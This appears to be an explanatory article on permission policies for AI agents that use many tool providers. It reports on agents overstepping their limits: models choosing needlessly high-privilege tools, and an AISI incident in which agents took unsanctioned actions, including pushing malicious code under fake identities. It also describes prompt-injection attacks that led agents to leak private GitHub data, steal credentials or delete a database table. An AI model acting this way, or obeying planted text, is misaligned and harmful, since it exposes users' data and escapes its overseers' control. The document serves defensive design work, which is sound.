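# Coarse and fine-grained permission policies for AI agents that use many tool providers

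## What makes a rule on an agent coarse or fine?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is a named operation with typed arguments, such as sending an email, where the arguments are the text and the address. The company, service or server that supplies a tool is its provider, and each provider defines its own permissions. An agent that handles a firm's email, code, calendar and customer records may therefore work under four separate permission systems. Whoever oversees the agent needs a policy across all of them, which is a set of rules that allows each tool call, refuses it or sends it to a person.

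A permission policy can consist of a few coarse rules or many fine ones. A coarse rule covers many tools, resources or providers at once, such as "this agent may not delete anything". A fine rule is limited to a particular tool, argument, resource, agent or task, such as "this agent may label issues in this one repository until Friday". Coarse rules are easy to read and check, but they fit any single task badly. Fine rules can fit a task closely, but they can become so numerous that the people writing them make mistakes and the people reviewing them stop reading. Much of the disagreement over which kind to use is about when fine rules become too numerous.

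Many agents reach their providers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of booking a flight. The booking system runs an MCP server that offers tools for searching flights, picking seats, reserving and paying. The assistant's software asks the server for a list of these tools, and the model picks which ones to call. MCP defines how the software and server exchange messages, but not who may call which tools. Until March 2025 it did not support OAuth, the usual way for a user to let a program act on an account without handing over a password.

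Authority comes from a credential, a secret key or token that the program presents with its requests. An OAuth credential carries scopes, which are named sets of operations that the provider lets a user grant. Scopes tend to be coarse. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of `email.send`, which permits sending email but doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task the user intended.

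### One token on GitHub

GitHub, where programmers keep code in repositories and report bugs in threads called issues, runs its own MCP server. Suppose a developer connects an assistant to it using a "classic" personal access token with the `repo` scope. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses this case to argue for agents that borrow extra authority for short periods. By the paper's count, the token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can reach. If the developer asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools, on that repository alone.

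If the developer has 50 repositories, the token covers roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, about 800 of which can change something, while the task uses two. The count is crude because a few tools take no repository.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes what an outsider can do with the surplus. The attack used prompt injection, in which text in material the agent reads makes it act against its user's instructions. The researchers placed such text in an issue on a public repository, where anybody may open one. When the owner asked the assistant to look at the open issues, it read the planted text, collected information from the owner's private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. The leaked information included the owner's salary and plans to move abroad.

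Invariant Labs point out that GitHub's server had no bug to fix, and the token permitted every call the assistant made. The assistant was what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. By default, the desktop application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but many users had already switched that setting to "always allow".

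### Instructions and enforced rules

The developer can usefully write "read only the repository I name" into the assistant's instructions, but the language model may not follow it. Surapani and colleagues hold that a prompt or system message cannot count as a point of enforcement. Enforcement needs software outside the model that checks the proposed call and can stop it.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models take more authority than they need when nothing stops them. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offered three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, and any of the six could finish the job. Low-privilege tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to privilege, such as a dropped connection. Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The best three stayed below 10%, but the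 failures affected even these models. GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Yang and colleagues then added a security principle to the system prompt, instructing the model to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. This reduced unnecessary use of elevated permissions, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail. They ran that test only on three small Qwen models, so a stronger model may well follow the principle better. Training the models to avoid excess privilege worked better than prompting, but Qwen3-8B still chose too much privilege in 27% of scenarios, compared with 65% without the training. None of these scenarios included an attacker.

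The kind of rule that checking software can apply depends on where it runs. Surapani and colleagues describe the trade-off. A check close to the model can use the task and the agent's earlier steps, but it fails if the agent finds another route to the tool. A check run by the provider is much harder to get around, but often the only information available to it is whose token it received.

### Seven ways to narrow a rule

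An author can narrow a rule along at least seven dimensions, more or less independently, so the same rule can be fine in one and coarse in another. The table shows these dimensions for the GitHub assistant.

| Dimension | Coarse setting | Fine setting |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Every connected service | GitHub only |
| Tool | Any GitHub tool | The tool that reads an issue |
| Argument | Any values | Update an existing issue, never create one |
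| Resource | Every repository the developer can reach | One named repository |
| Acting agent | Any program that holds the token | This assistant, excluding helper agents it starts |
| Task | Whatever the developer asks for | Summarising this repository's open issues |
| Time | Until somebody revokes it | One hour |

Surapani and colleagues would add a level for data, which covers how much of a tool's output the model can read. A rule might let the agent open a customer record but with the card number hidden.

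GitHub's controls show that a rule can be fine in one respect and coarse in another. Whoever configures GitHub's MCP server can switch on whole groups of tools or single tools by name, and a read-only setting overrides both (GitHub, 2026). Tool descriptions use up the model's working context, so switching on fewer tools has a practical benefit apart from security. GitHub (2025) found that loading three to ten commonly used tools instead of the default groups cut that use by roughly 60 to 90%.

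Suppose the developer switches on only the two tools for reading issues and leaves the classic token in place. This rule is very fine on the tool dimension. It would have stopped the Invariant Labs pull request, because the assistant would have had no GitHub tool for creating one. But the rule is as coarse as before on the resource dimension, so planted text can still cause the assistant to read the issues of every private repository. If the assistant can also send email, it could leak their contents that way.

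The underlying token doesn't get any narrower either. According to GitHub, several read-only tools, including the one that fetches the logs of a failed build, still require the broad `repo` scope. A developer using a classic token has to grant write access to let the assistant read a log, and then rely on the server's settings to block writes.

A distinction can also move from one dimension to another. In October 2025 GitHub (2025) merged its tools for creating and updating issues into a single tool, with an argument that selects the operation. Before the merge, a policy could allow updates and refuse new issues by tool name, but afterwards it needed a rule on the argument. Someone who had enabled the merged tool by name therefore had a coarser rule than the old names gave, without having chosen it.

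Time differs from the rest because an expiry date usually stands in for the end of the task. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can stay valid after its task ends or expire halfway through, and that a call that is fine as a task's first step may be wrong as its fiftieth.

A tighter rule is not always longer. Invariant Labs propose limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule is very coarse by the usual measure, because it names no repository and applies to every repository tool alike. But because it compares each call with the ones before it, it blocks the attack they present. It would also block any legitimate task that spans two repositories. Their proposal calls for some caution, since they were promoting a product that enforces such rules.

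### Over-grants and under-grants

A rule can grant authority the task does not need, which is an over-grant, or withhold authority the task does need, which is an under-grant. Parkinson and colleagues treat a permission as a pair, an operation and the resource it acts on. If *G* is the set of pairs the policy grants and *N* is the set the task needs, the over-grant is everything in *G* but not in *N*, and the under-grant is everything in *N* but not in *G*. For the issue summary, the classic token's over-grant is about 1,998 pairs and its under-grant is zero.

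The obvious fix is a narrower token. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes "fine-grained" tokens, which the developer can restrict to chosen repositories, to read or write access for each kind of content, and to a set number of days. With a token that could only read the one public repository, the assistant could not have opened the private repositories or published anything, and either limit would have stopped the attack.

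Then the developer asks the assistant to fix a failing build. This requires changing code, which the token that suited the previous task doesn't allow. The next task may concern a different repository. Parkinson and colleagues see this as the central difficulty with agents: a conventional program does one job, so its needs are stable enough to write down, whereas a general assistant's needs change with each request and sometimes in the middle of one. The narrow token can even be too strict and too permissive at once, by blocking code changes while still granting access to issues that the build fix doesn't need.

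The developer could make a new token for each job, but GitHub allows only 50 fine-grained tokens per user. A developer with 50 repositories who wanted separate read and write tokens for each would need 100. Fine-grained tokens also don't work for some jobs, such as contributing to a public repository where the developer is not a member. The only personal token that works there is a classic one, which also gives access to every other repository the developer can access.

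Under-grants are also easier to notice than over-grants, because they stop the work and somebody complains. An over-grant has no visible effect until an attacker exploits it or a model uses it by mistake, so ordinary use will steadily push a policy towards granting more.

### Least privilege and its rivals

The idea that a program should hold only the authority its job needs is much older than agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* included it, under the name least privilege, among eight principles for designing secure systems. It became the most famous of the eight, but two others matter just as much here. Economy of mechanism means keeping protection machinery small and simple. Psychological acceptability means making the interface easy enough that people routinely apply the protection correctly.

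Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a protection mechanism should be small because normal use does not reveal flaws that allow improper access. People have to find those flaws by inspection, which works only on something small. They also argued that controls should match users' own picture of what they want to protect, because users make more mistakes when they have to translate that picture into a quite different language.

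For an agent with many tools, least privilege conflicts with both economy of mechanism and psychological acceptability. Matching permissions more closely to a task requires more distinctions, such as by tool, repository or hour. Strictly, economy of mechanism concerns the software that checks calls, and a small program can look up a call in a long list. But finer distinctions complicate that program, because it has to parse arguments or remember earlier calls. The reason for the principle also applies to the list, since an entry that wrongly allows too much goes unnoticed in normal use. The main effect of a longer list is on psychological acceptability. The developer thinks "summarise these issues and don't touch anything else", but has to write the policy in terms of scopes, tool names and repository identifiers, with a different vocabulary for each provider.

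The number of rules grows quickly as they become finer, because the dimensions multiply. Suppose an organisation's agent uses 4 providers, each with 40 tools and 50 resources (repositories, mailboxes, folders, customer accounts). One rule per provider makes 4 rules, which a person can read in a few seconds. One rule per tool makes 4 × 40 = 160, perhaps an afternoon's careful work. One rule for each tool on each resource makes 4 × 40 × 50 = 8,000. Three agents with different jobs would need 24,000, even without conditions on arguments or time limits.

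In practice, an author can refuse everything by default and list only the exceptions instead of writing out 8,000 lines. For the issue summary, that list has two entries. The policy still covers all 8,000 combinations, though, and the author never considered the 7,998 refusals one by one. Some of them turn out to be wrong when the developer asks for the build fix.

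## Why does the same permission mean different things at different providers?

The count of 8,000 combinations is based on the assumption that all four providers divide authority into the same kinds of permissions. In practice, each provider divides it differently. Someone who wants an agent to be "read only" everywhere has to look for the closest setting at each provider, and sometimes there isn't one.

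### Translating "read only"

GitHub gives OAuth apps separate read, write and admin scopes for an organisation's membership, but not for source code. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the `repo` scope covers reading and writing code in public and private repositories, along with webhooks, collaborators and an organisation's team memberships. *Authorizing OAuth apps* adds that developers currently can't limit source code access to reading. An OAuth app that needs to read private code must therefore also get write access, although GitHub's fine-grained personal access tokens can be limited to reading.

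Google's `gmail.modify` scope lets an app read, compose and send mail, and excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Microsoft's `Mail.ReadWrite.Shared` permission lets an app create, read, update and delete mail, but not send it. A rule that "the agent may read and write email" would therefore let the agent send messages from a Gmail account but not from a Microsoft one. Someone who wants the agent to prepare drafts for a person to send can allow that with one Microsoft permission, but every Gmail scope that allows creating drafts also allows sending.

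Even the order of the levels is open to dispute. Google sorts Gmail scopes into three tiers that determine how much review an app must pass, and it puts `gmail.readonly` in the strictest tier and `gmail.send` in the middle one, although most people would rank reading below writing. Both orders are reasonable, since an app that can read can copy the whole mailbox, while an app that can only send can't read any mail but can email anyone in the user's name.

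The same permission name can also cover different amounts of data. Programs use Microsoft Graph to reach Microsoft's mail, files, calendars and user directories, and many Graph permissions come in two versions. For example, `AccessReview.Read.All` lets an app acting for a signed-in user read the access reviews (checks on who has access to what) that this user can see, but it lets an app running with nobody signed in read every access review in the organisation.

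Databases and local files don't use scopes. A database grants privileges to an account, often through a role, which is a named set of privileges. An operating system controls access to files by account and file path.

| System | What divides authority | Nearest setting to "read only" | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub OAuth app | Scopes | `repo` | Also allows changes to code |
| Gmail | Scopes | `gmail.readonly` | Covers the whole mailbox and its settings |
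| Microsoft Graph | Permissions, with or without a signed-in user | A permission with `Read` in its name | Reach depends on whether a user is signed in |
| SQL database | Accounts and roles | An account that can only run `SELECT` queries | Several programs may share one account |
| Local files | Accounts and paths | Read access to named folders | Somebody has to list the folders |

### Labels that every tool could share

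MCP leaves permission checks to each server, and some servers perform none. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) contrasts this with Android, where the operating system controls every app's access to the camera or location. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that about 30% of 7,973 live servers used OAuth, 29% used fixed keys or tokens, and many others exposed their tools without any authentication. A policy written in OAuth scopes would not work on the roughly 70% of servers that don't use OAuth.

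MCP defines four optional labels that a server can give a tool: read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, and "open-world", meaning that the tool deals with outside parties. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) call these labels hints, because a tool marked read-only can still delete files. The agent's software should assume the worst about an unlabelled tool and rely on labels only from servers it has reason to trust.

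Most tools carry too little labelling for a general rule to rely on. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the labels of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry. They found at least one label on 74% of the tools, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four labels on every one. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no label. A "read only" rule that followed the protocol's cautious defaults would refuse these unlabelled tools, whatever they do. Only the destructive label describes the severity of a change, and it has no meaning on a read-only tool. Just 12.9% of all tools carried it in a meaningful form.

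### When no grant is the smallest

An overseer could ask for least privilege at each provider instead of "read only". In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) checked whether a task always has a single smallest grant.

For a permission *s*, let *M*(*s*) be the set of operations that the provider allows under it. A grant *F* is a set of permissions. Its footprint *A*(*F*) is the set of all operations it allows, which is the union of *M*(*s*) over every *s* in *F*. A task *T* is a set of operations, and *F* is sufficient for *T* if *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*). A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own. When a task has several minimal grants with different footprints, those footprints form an antichain, meaning that none contains another, so there is no smallest one.

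Take the task of reading a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Two scopes are minimal for it:

| Scope | Methods it authorises | Services reached | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

Each scope authorises methods that the other does not. The first authorises about half as many methods as the second, but the second can change less. Despite its name, the second can still change something. Xu classified methods mainly by the type of web request, so some of the 61 may be harmless. Least privilege rules out any scope larger than these two, but it doesn't determine which of them to grant.

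Xu computed how often this happens from tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Google's tables cover 23,852 methods in 517 programming interfaces, and 46% of the methods that need a scope accept any one of several scopes. Microsoft's table for Graph links 919 permissions to operations through 22,305 entries. These entries fall into three modes: an app acting for a work user, for a personal user, or alone.

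On Graph, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had no unique smallest grant, depending on the mode, though the 33.3% figure is based on only 24 tasks. On Google, 3.2% of 2,822 tasks had none. Many of these cases repeat the same choice, and the 90 affected Google tasks have 24 distinct antichains among them.

Xu generated the tasks from the tables. Each Google task consisted of all the methods for one type of resource, and each Graph task consisted of operations whose addresses began the same way. No task came from a deployed agent, so the 30% describes Microsoft's permission table and doesn't predict how often a real agent would face the choice. The tables also omit limits on particular resources, such as one mailbox or folder, but Xu argues that including these could only increase the number of incomparable grants.

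The choice between minimal grants can greatly change how many operations are within reach. One minimal grant for editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel reaches 6 operations, while another reaches 265. For managing Firebase projects on Google, one reaches 248 and another reaches 12,247.

### Putting privilege on a single scale

A common way to compare permissions is to give each one a number. Microsoft assigns almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. FORTIS, a benchmark that tests whether agents take too much authority, uses five levels, from observing to bulk administration, and rates a set of tools by its highest level. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues also used five levels, and its reviewers removed scenarios in which the contrast was ambiguous. That is sensible in a test, but a real provider's catalogue still contains ambiguous cases.

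Xu found that Microsoft's four-level rating gave the same value to many incomparable pairs of grants, in which neither grant contains the other. It tied 67.4% of these pairs when an app acted for a work user and 74.4% when the app acted alone. These figures overstate the effect of incomparability, because the rating also tied about 61% of pairs in which one grant contains the other. When Xu counted each distinct pair only once, the rates for the two kinds of pair were nearly the same. The main problem is that four levels are too few to separate hundreds of permissions, and this would hold even if every task had a unique smallest grant.

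Google publishes no such scale, so Xu rebuilt the FORTIS ladder from the names and request types of Google's methods. Three versions of the ladder gave the same rank to both permissions in 90.7% to 98.7% of incomparable Google pairs. The version that used only request types did so for 92.0% of incomparable pairs on Google and 89.0% to 92.0% on Graph, which suggests that the high figures for Google come mostly from the ladder.

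One of Xu's main examples is weaker than it looks. An app that manages OAuth permission grants on Graph can use `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 operations, or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11. Microsoft puts both at level 4, the top level. That rating is defensible for the 11 operations despite their small footprint, because they manage permission grants, and Microsoft warns that permissions for granting authorisation can let an app give further privileges to itself or to others. A footprint counts only the operations a permission allows directly and leaves out any further privileges its holder could obtain.

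Using several measures avoids the ties, but two measures can rank the same pair of grants in opposite orders. Xu scored grants on how many operations they allow, how many of those change something, how many services they reach, and whether they touch administrative functions. Two of these measures conflicted for 28.7% of the 150 incomparable Google pairs, as with BigQuery. On Graph, this happened for 23.4% of pairs in the work-user mode and 15.7% in the app-only mode. To rank such a pair, an overseer has to decide which risk matters more.

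### Where the ambiguity comes from

In the largest group of incomparable pairs, between 41% and 67% of the total, one permission is coarse but covers a narrow area, while the other is fine but covers a wide one. Xu put a pair in this group only after it had failed two other tests, so the group is partly a catch-all. In another 28% to 46% of pairs, each grant reaches services that the other does not. In the remaining 5% to 13%, one grant reaches more while the other allows more changes.

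A provider could remove any of these antichains by adding a permission that covers only what the competing grants share. Xu attributes Google's lower rate of ambiguity to its scopes being finer than Microsoft's permissions. But adding permissions gives people more names to tell apart. Gmail already has 14 scopes, and as many as seven of them are mutually incomparable.

Xu simulated 23,448 workflows on Google's tables, requesting the narrowest available scope at each step. In about 99% of them, the final authority was also minimal for the whole workflow.

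Xu then gave the choice to six frontier models from six vendors. When every option was minimal and the models saw only permission names, they picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6% of the time. When they were also told how many operations each grant allowed, they picked the one with the fewest 79.9% of the time. So part of the problem is that permission names don't show how many operations they cover.

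In a second test, the options also included needlessly large grants. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of decisions they chose a grant when another option was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. The models chose from a list, whereas a deployed agent has to write its own request and could ask for too little or name a scope that doesn't exist. MiniScope, a system that computes permission sets for agents, breaks ties between minimal grants with a scoring formula.

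Xu compares grants only within a single provider, where one grant's footprint can contain another's. Grants from different providers cannot be compared this way. If an agent could send a message through either Gmail or Microsoft, the two grants would have no operations in common, so neither could be called the smaller one. A general rule needs another way to compare them.

### Rules about consequences

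Sending email through Gmail has the same consequence as sending it through Microsoft. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a system that bases permissions on consequences. The user writes rules about consequences, such as spending money, sending information or deleting something, and sets each one to "allow", "ask" or "never". A language model reads each tool's name, description and arguments and labels the tool with the consequences it can have. A program between the agent and the tools then applies the matching rule to each call, or the strictest rule if several match. If the model can't label a tool confidently, the user decides.

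This depends on the labels being right. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and chose 120 for testing, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each tool independently and agreed closely. Yan then compared their action labels, such as read, send or delete, with those from four automatic methods.

| Method | Whole set of labels correct | Main action correct |
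|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Copying the most similarly worded tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| OAuth-style read, write or admin level | 16.7% | 75.8% |

Yan had used 20 of the tools to improve the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model got the whole set of actions right for 69.0% and the main action right for 90.0%. OAuth-style levels scored low partly because the method put each tool at one of three levels and then gave it every action in that level. A "write" scope has the same problem, since it can match a tool's main action fairly often and still not separate sending from deleting.

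Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action to see how the model's labelling errors would affect a policy. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and blocked 4% of those they should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The remaining misses were tools the model labelled wrongly with high confidence.

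The test set was deliberately hard, so the model might label an ordinary collection of tools more accurately. But the labels rest on descriptions written by each tool's provider, so an attacker could do worse damage with misleading descriptions, which Yan didn't test. Labels could also change from run to run. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five of them received different action labels, while ten clear tools never did. Yan concludes that the labelling is too unreliable to serve as a security boundary by itself. Yan also ran a user study on whether people write good rules of this kind.

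Even better labels can't distinguish between calls to the same tool, because the system labels a tool once, when the agent discovers it, and doesn't examine the arguments of each call. GitHub's merged issue tool would get one set of labels for both creating and updating issues. A database tool that runs any query could list this month's orders or erase the customer table, and a "never delete" rule must either block both or allow both.

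### What MCP servers can reach

Tools that can do many different things are common. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP servers for calls to sensitive functions. They found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions, such as starting other programs, in 1,237 (48%), file functions in 613 and memory functions in 25. These counts show that many servers get their authority from the operating system, where no provider's scopes apply. They don't show what permissions anybody granted or whether the agent can trigger the functions.

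Use is also shifting towards tools that take actions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 public MCP tools and estimated their use from download counts. Tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, since a downloaded tool may never run.

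General-purpose tools undermine provider-specific rules because they give the agent another way to reach the same data. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access token. Even a careful rule on the Drive tool does not restrict the other two routes.

*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares the permissions that 254 MCP servers for SQL databases request with the operations in their code. It sorts operations into three classes (reading, writing and administration). For 207 of the servers (81.5%), the setup instructions requested a higher class of permission than any operation in the code needed. Forty-seven servers requested full control of the database, though 31 of these only read or inserted records. The comparison leaves out queries configured only at runtime, so a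 few of the broad requests may be justified.

If a user follows such instructions and then declares the agent "read only", the database does not enforce that rule. Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with a reporting server that was meant only to read data but held an administrator's credential. Hostile text in the agent's context led the agent to delete a table of users' names and email addresses, and the database accepted the command as authorised.

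### What a rule across providers can express

Ma and colleagues also built a check that would have stopped the deletion. It runs on the database's host machine, outside the MCP server, and reads each outgoing SQL command. It blocks any command above the level an administrator set for that server. A three-level rule works here because the check reads the command itself, and because reading, writing and administration form a reasonable order in SQL. However, the rule can't limit which tables the server may read.

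At other providers, a rule like this needs a translation that someone has checked by hand, because permission names are a poor guide to what they allow. Microsoft warns that an app with Graph's `Application.ReadWrite.All` permission can manage other apps' credentials and so act with their privileges. Judged by its name, that permission might seem to fit a policy that allows writing but not administration.

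Translations also go out of date. From 31 December 2026, an app with `Mail.ReadWrite` will no longer be able to edit the subject, text or recipients of a message that has already arrived, according to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026). It will need a new permission that requires an administrator's consent. The old permission keeps its name, so a policy that mentions it will look the same after the change. Any failures will be noticeable because this change narrows the permission, but a change that widened a permission could go unnoticed.

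A general rule can at least record how to choose between incomparable grants. For example, "Prefer the grant that can change the least, then the one that reaches the least" would pick the read-only scope in the BigQuery case. A company more worried about leaks might reverse the order. Whoever writes the rule has to state the preference, because the providers' tables don't contain it.

Some rules have to cover more than one provider. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers point out that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on what else the agent can use in the same session. If the agent reads private mail and can also post to a public repository, planted text can get it to post the mail there. Gmail's and GitHub's scopes can't refer to each other, so a rule that blocks public posting once the agent has read private data has to be enforced by software that monitors calls to both.

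## What do a few rules that apply everywhere protect, and what do they miss?

"No public posting once the agent has read private data" is a coarse rule. It names no provider, so it also covers tools that someone connects later, as long as the software treats unknown tools as able to read private data and to post. It also forbids a combination of calls, which a list of separately permitted calls cannot do. A person can read ten such rules in a few minutes and notice a bad one, which is hard to do with 8,000 rules.

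### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", named the best-known dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out, all together.

The GitHub attack by Invariant Labs combined access to private data, text planted by an attacker, and a way to send data out. Such attacks work because the model receives the planted text in the same stream as the user's request and can't reliably distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's. Removing any one of the three ingredients prevents private data from leaking this way. The ability to send data out is the hardest to remove, because any web request can carry data, including one that loads an image.

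When researchers found such leaks in commercial products, the vendors usually blocked the route the data took out. Willison points out that no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from several sources, as MCP encourages them to do. A single product can also contain all three ingredients. Later in 2025, Willison described an attack on Google's Antigravity coding tool. Tiny text on a web page led the agent to collect credentials and code and send them out through its own browser.

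Reviewing providers one at a time would miss most of these combinations. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for the three ingredients. They confirmed 128 servers that bring in outside text, 155 that reach private data and 96 that can send data out, but only 2 that do all three. There are about 1.9 million ways to pick one server for each role (128 × 155 × 96), too many for anyone to list, but one general rule covers them all.

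Zhao and colleagues also built ten chains from popular tools, nine of which crossed servers, and attacked each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain worked eight times out of ten. It fetched a web page, read a local file and sent it through Gmail.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working unsupervised should have at most two of these properties in one session:

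- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

A session lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context, which is the text the model has in front of it.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages an inbox. In the forbidden session, it can read mail from anybody (A), search the whole inbox (B) and write to any address (C). A spam message contains instructions to gather the inbox's contents and forward them to the attacker. The assistant follows them, using only the kinds of calls that its normal work requires.

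In a permitted session, the assistant still reads all mail and searches the inbox, but its sending tool accepts only trusted recipients. The model may still follow instructions planted in spam, but the tool blocks messages to the attacker's address. The planted text could also put false statements in the user's summary, which Meta considers less serious. The developer could instead keep C and give up A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders.

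Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it covers making changes as well as sending messages. An agent that reads strangers' text and holds a database administrator's credential therefore breaks the rule even if it can't send anything out.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected to one of the pairs it allows. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he argued that untrustworthy input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, planted text could make such an agent vandalise a public website. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. The objection seems right, and it shows the usual difficulty with coarse rules, which get longer with each correction. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

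### Work that needs all three

Plenty of ordinary work needs all three properties. A coding assistant has them when it reads a stranger's bug report, searches the company's private code for the cause and opens a pull request. So does a mail assistant that answers new customers by looking up their accounts.

Meta allows such work under supervision, usually with a person approving the risky action. In its example, a travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, so it asks before making any booking or payment. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approvals work poorly for background jobs because nobody is there to give them.

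The agent can also start a fresh session between two stages of the work. This helps only if the new session starts clean, since a summary carried over from the old one could contain the planted text. Within a single session, the software can instead let the agent browse the web first, then turn off its outside communication for the rest of the session before opening internal systems. This suits a job that ends in a private report, but the coding assistant still has to open its pull request at the end.

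### Keeping track of a session

To enforce a rule about combinations, software has to remember what the agent has read. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a test of a rule that allowed all reading but blocked external email once both untrusted and sensitive data had entered the context. Without enforcement, the agent failed all five trials that contained an attack. With the rule in place, it tried to send six external emails across five trials, and the software blocked all six. The checks roughly doubled the average running time, from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds. Five trials can show that the mechanism works, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often it would fail.

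*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a rule that gives a session the sensitivity level of the most sensitive item the agent has read so far. In one example, the agent reads a restricted legal memo, and the software blocks its next outbound call and ends the session. The software can apply this rule without judging what a message contains, but it would therefore also block a harmless message, such as a lunch invitation.

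More selective tracking tries to work out whether the sensitive data reached the outgoing call, but simple versions make many errors. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares two trackers on 400 scenarios. FIDES, which treats any path from a source to an outgoing call as strong evidence of a leak, raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 real flows. Many of the misses involved data that the agent had rephrased or reused in a later session. NeuroTaint, the paper's own tracker, raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 flows.

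### Sandboxes and network allowlists

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses software can reach. A network allowlist lists the addresses the software may contact and blocks all others. Both apply to a tool even if its name or description is wrong. In Meta's example, a web research assistant uses a sandboxed browser with no saved logins, so an attacker who plants text for it to read has little private data to steal.

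Isolation protects less when the agent connects the isolated parts. Errico and colleagues note that an agent connected to several MCP servers bridges the network boundaries between them. An allowlist also permits both good and bad uses of an approved address. In the attack by Invariant Labs, the private data left through GitHub, which almost any coding agent's allowlist would include.

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shows what can happen when the network limit is too loose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious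 code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, so they didn't escape their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI therefore warns against inferring how often this would happen elsewhere.

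The Rule of Two would probably have allowed this set-up, because the agents could read untrusted pages and communicate externally, but the sandbox kept them away from AISI's other systems. The incident also did not depend on an attacker planting text, since the agents were pursuing their assigned task.

AISI's remedies include fine-grained network controls, which it already used in its other evaluations, and monitoring that can block actions during a run. A short allowlist of download sites would have prevented much of the activity, but some of it took place on GitHub, which also hosts tools to download. A rule that allows downloads from GitHub but blocks posts must specify the operation as well as the address.

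### Broad grants without an attacker

A broad grant leaves the model to choose how much of its authority to use. Yang and colleagues found that many models chose needlessly powerful tools in ToolPrivBench, a set of simulated scenarios, and that the rate varied widely with the kind of extra power. Qwen3.5-397B chose the stronger tools in 42% of scenarios where they offered administrator authority and 46% where they skipped a safety check, but in only 13% where they affected more users or resources than necessary.

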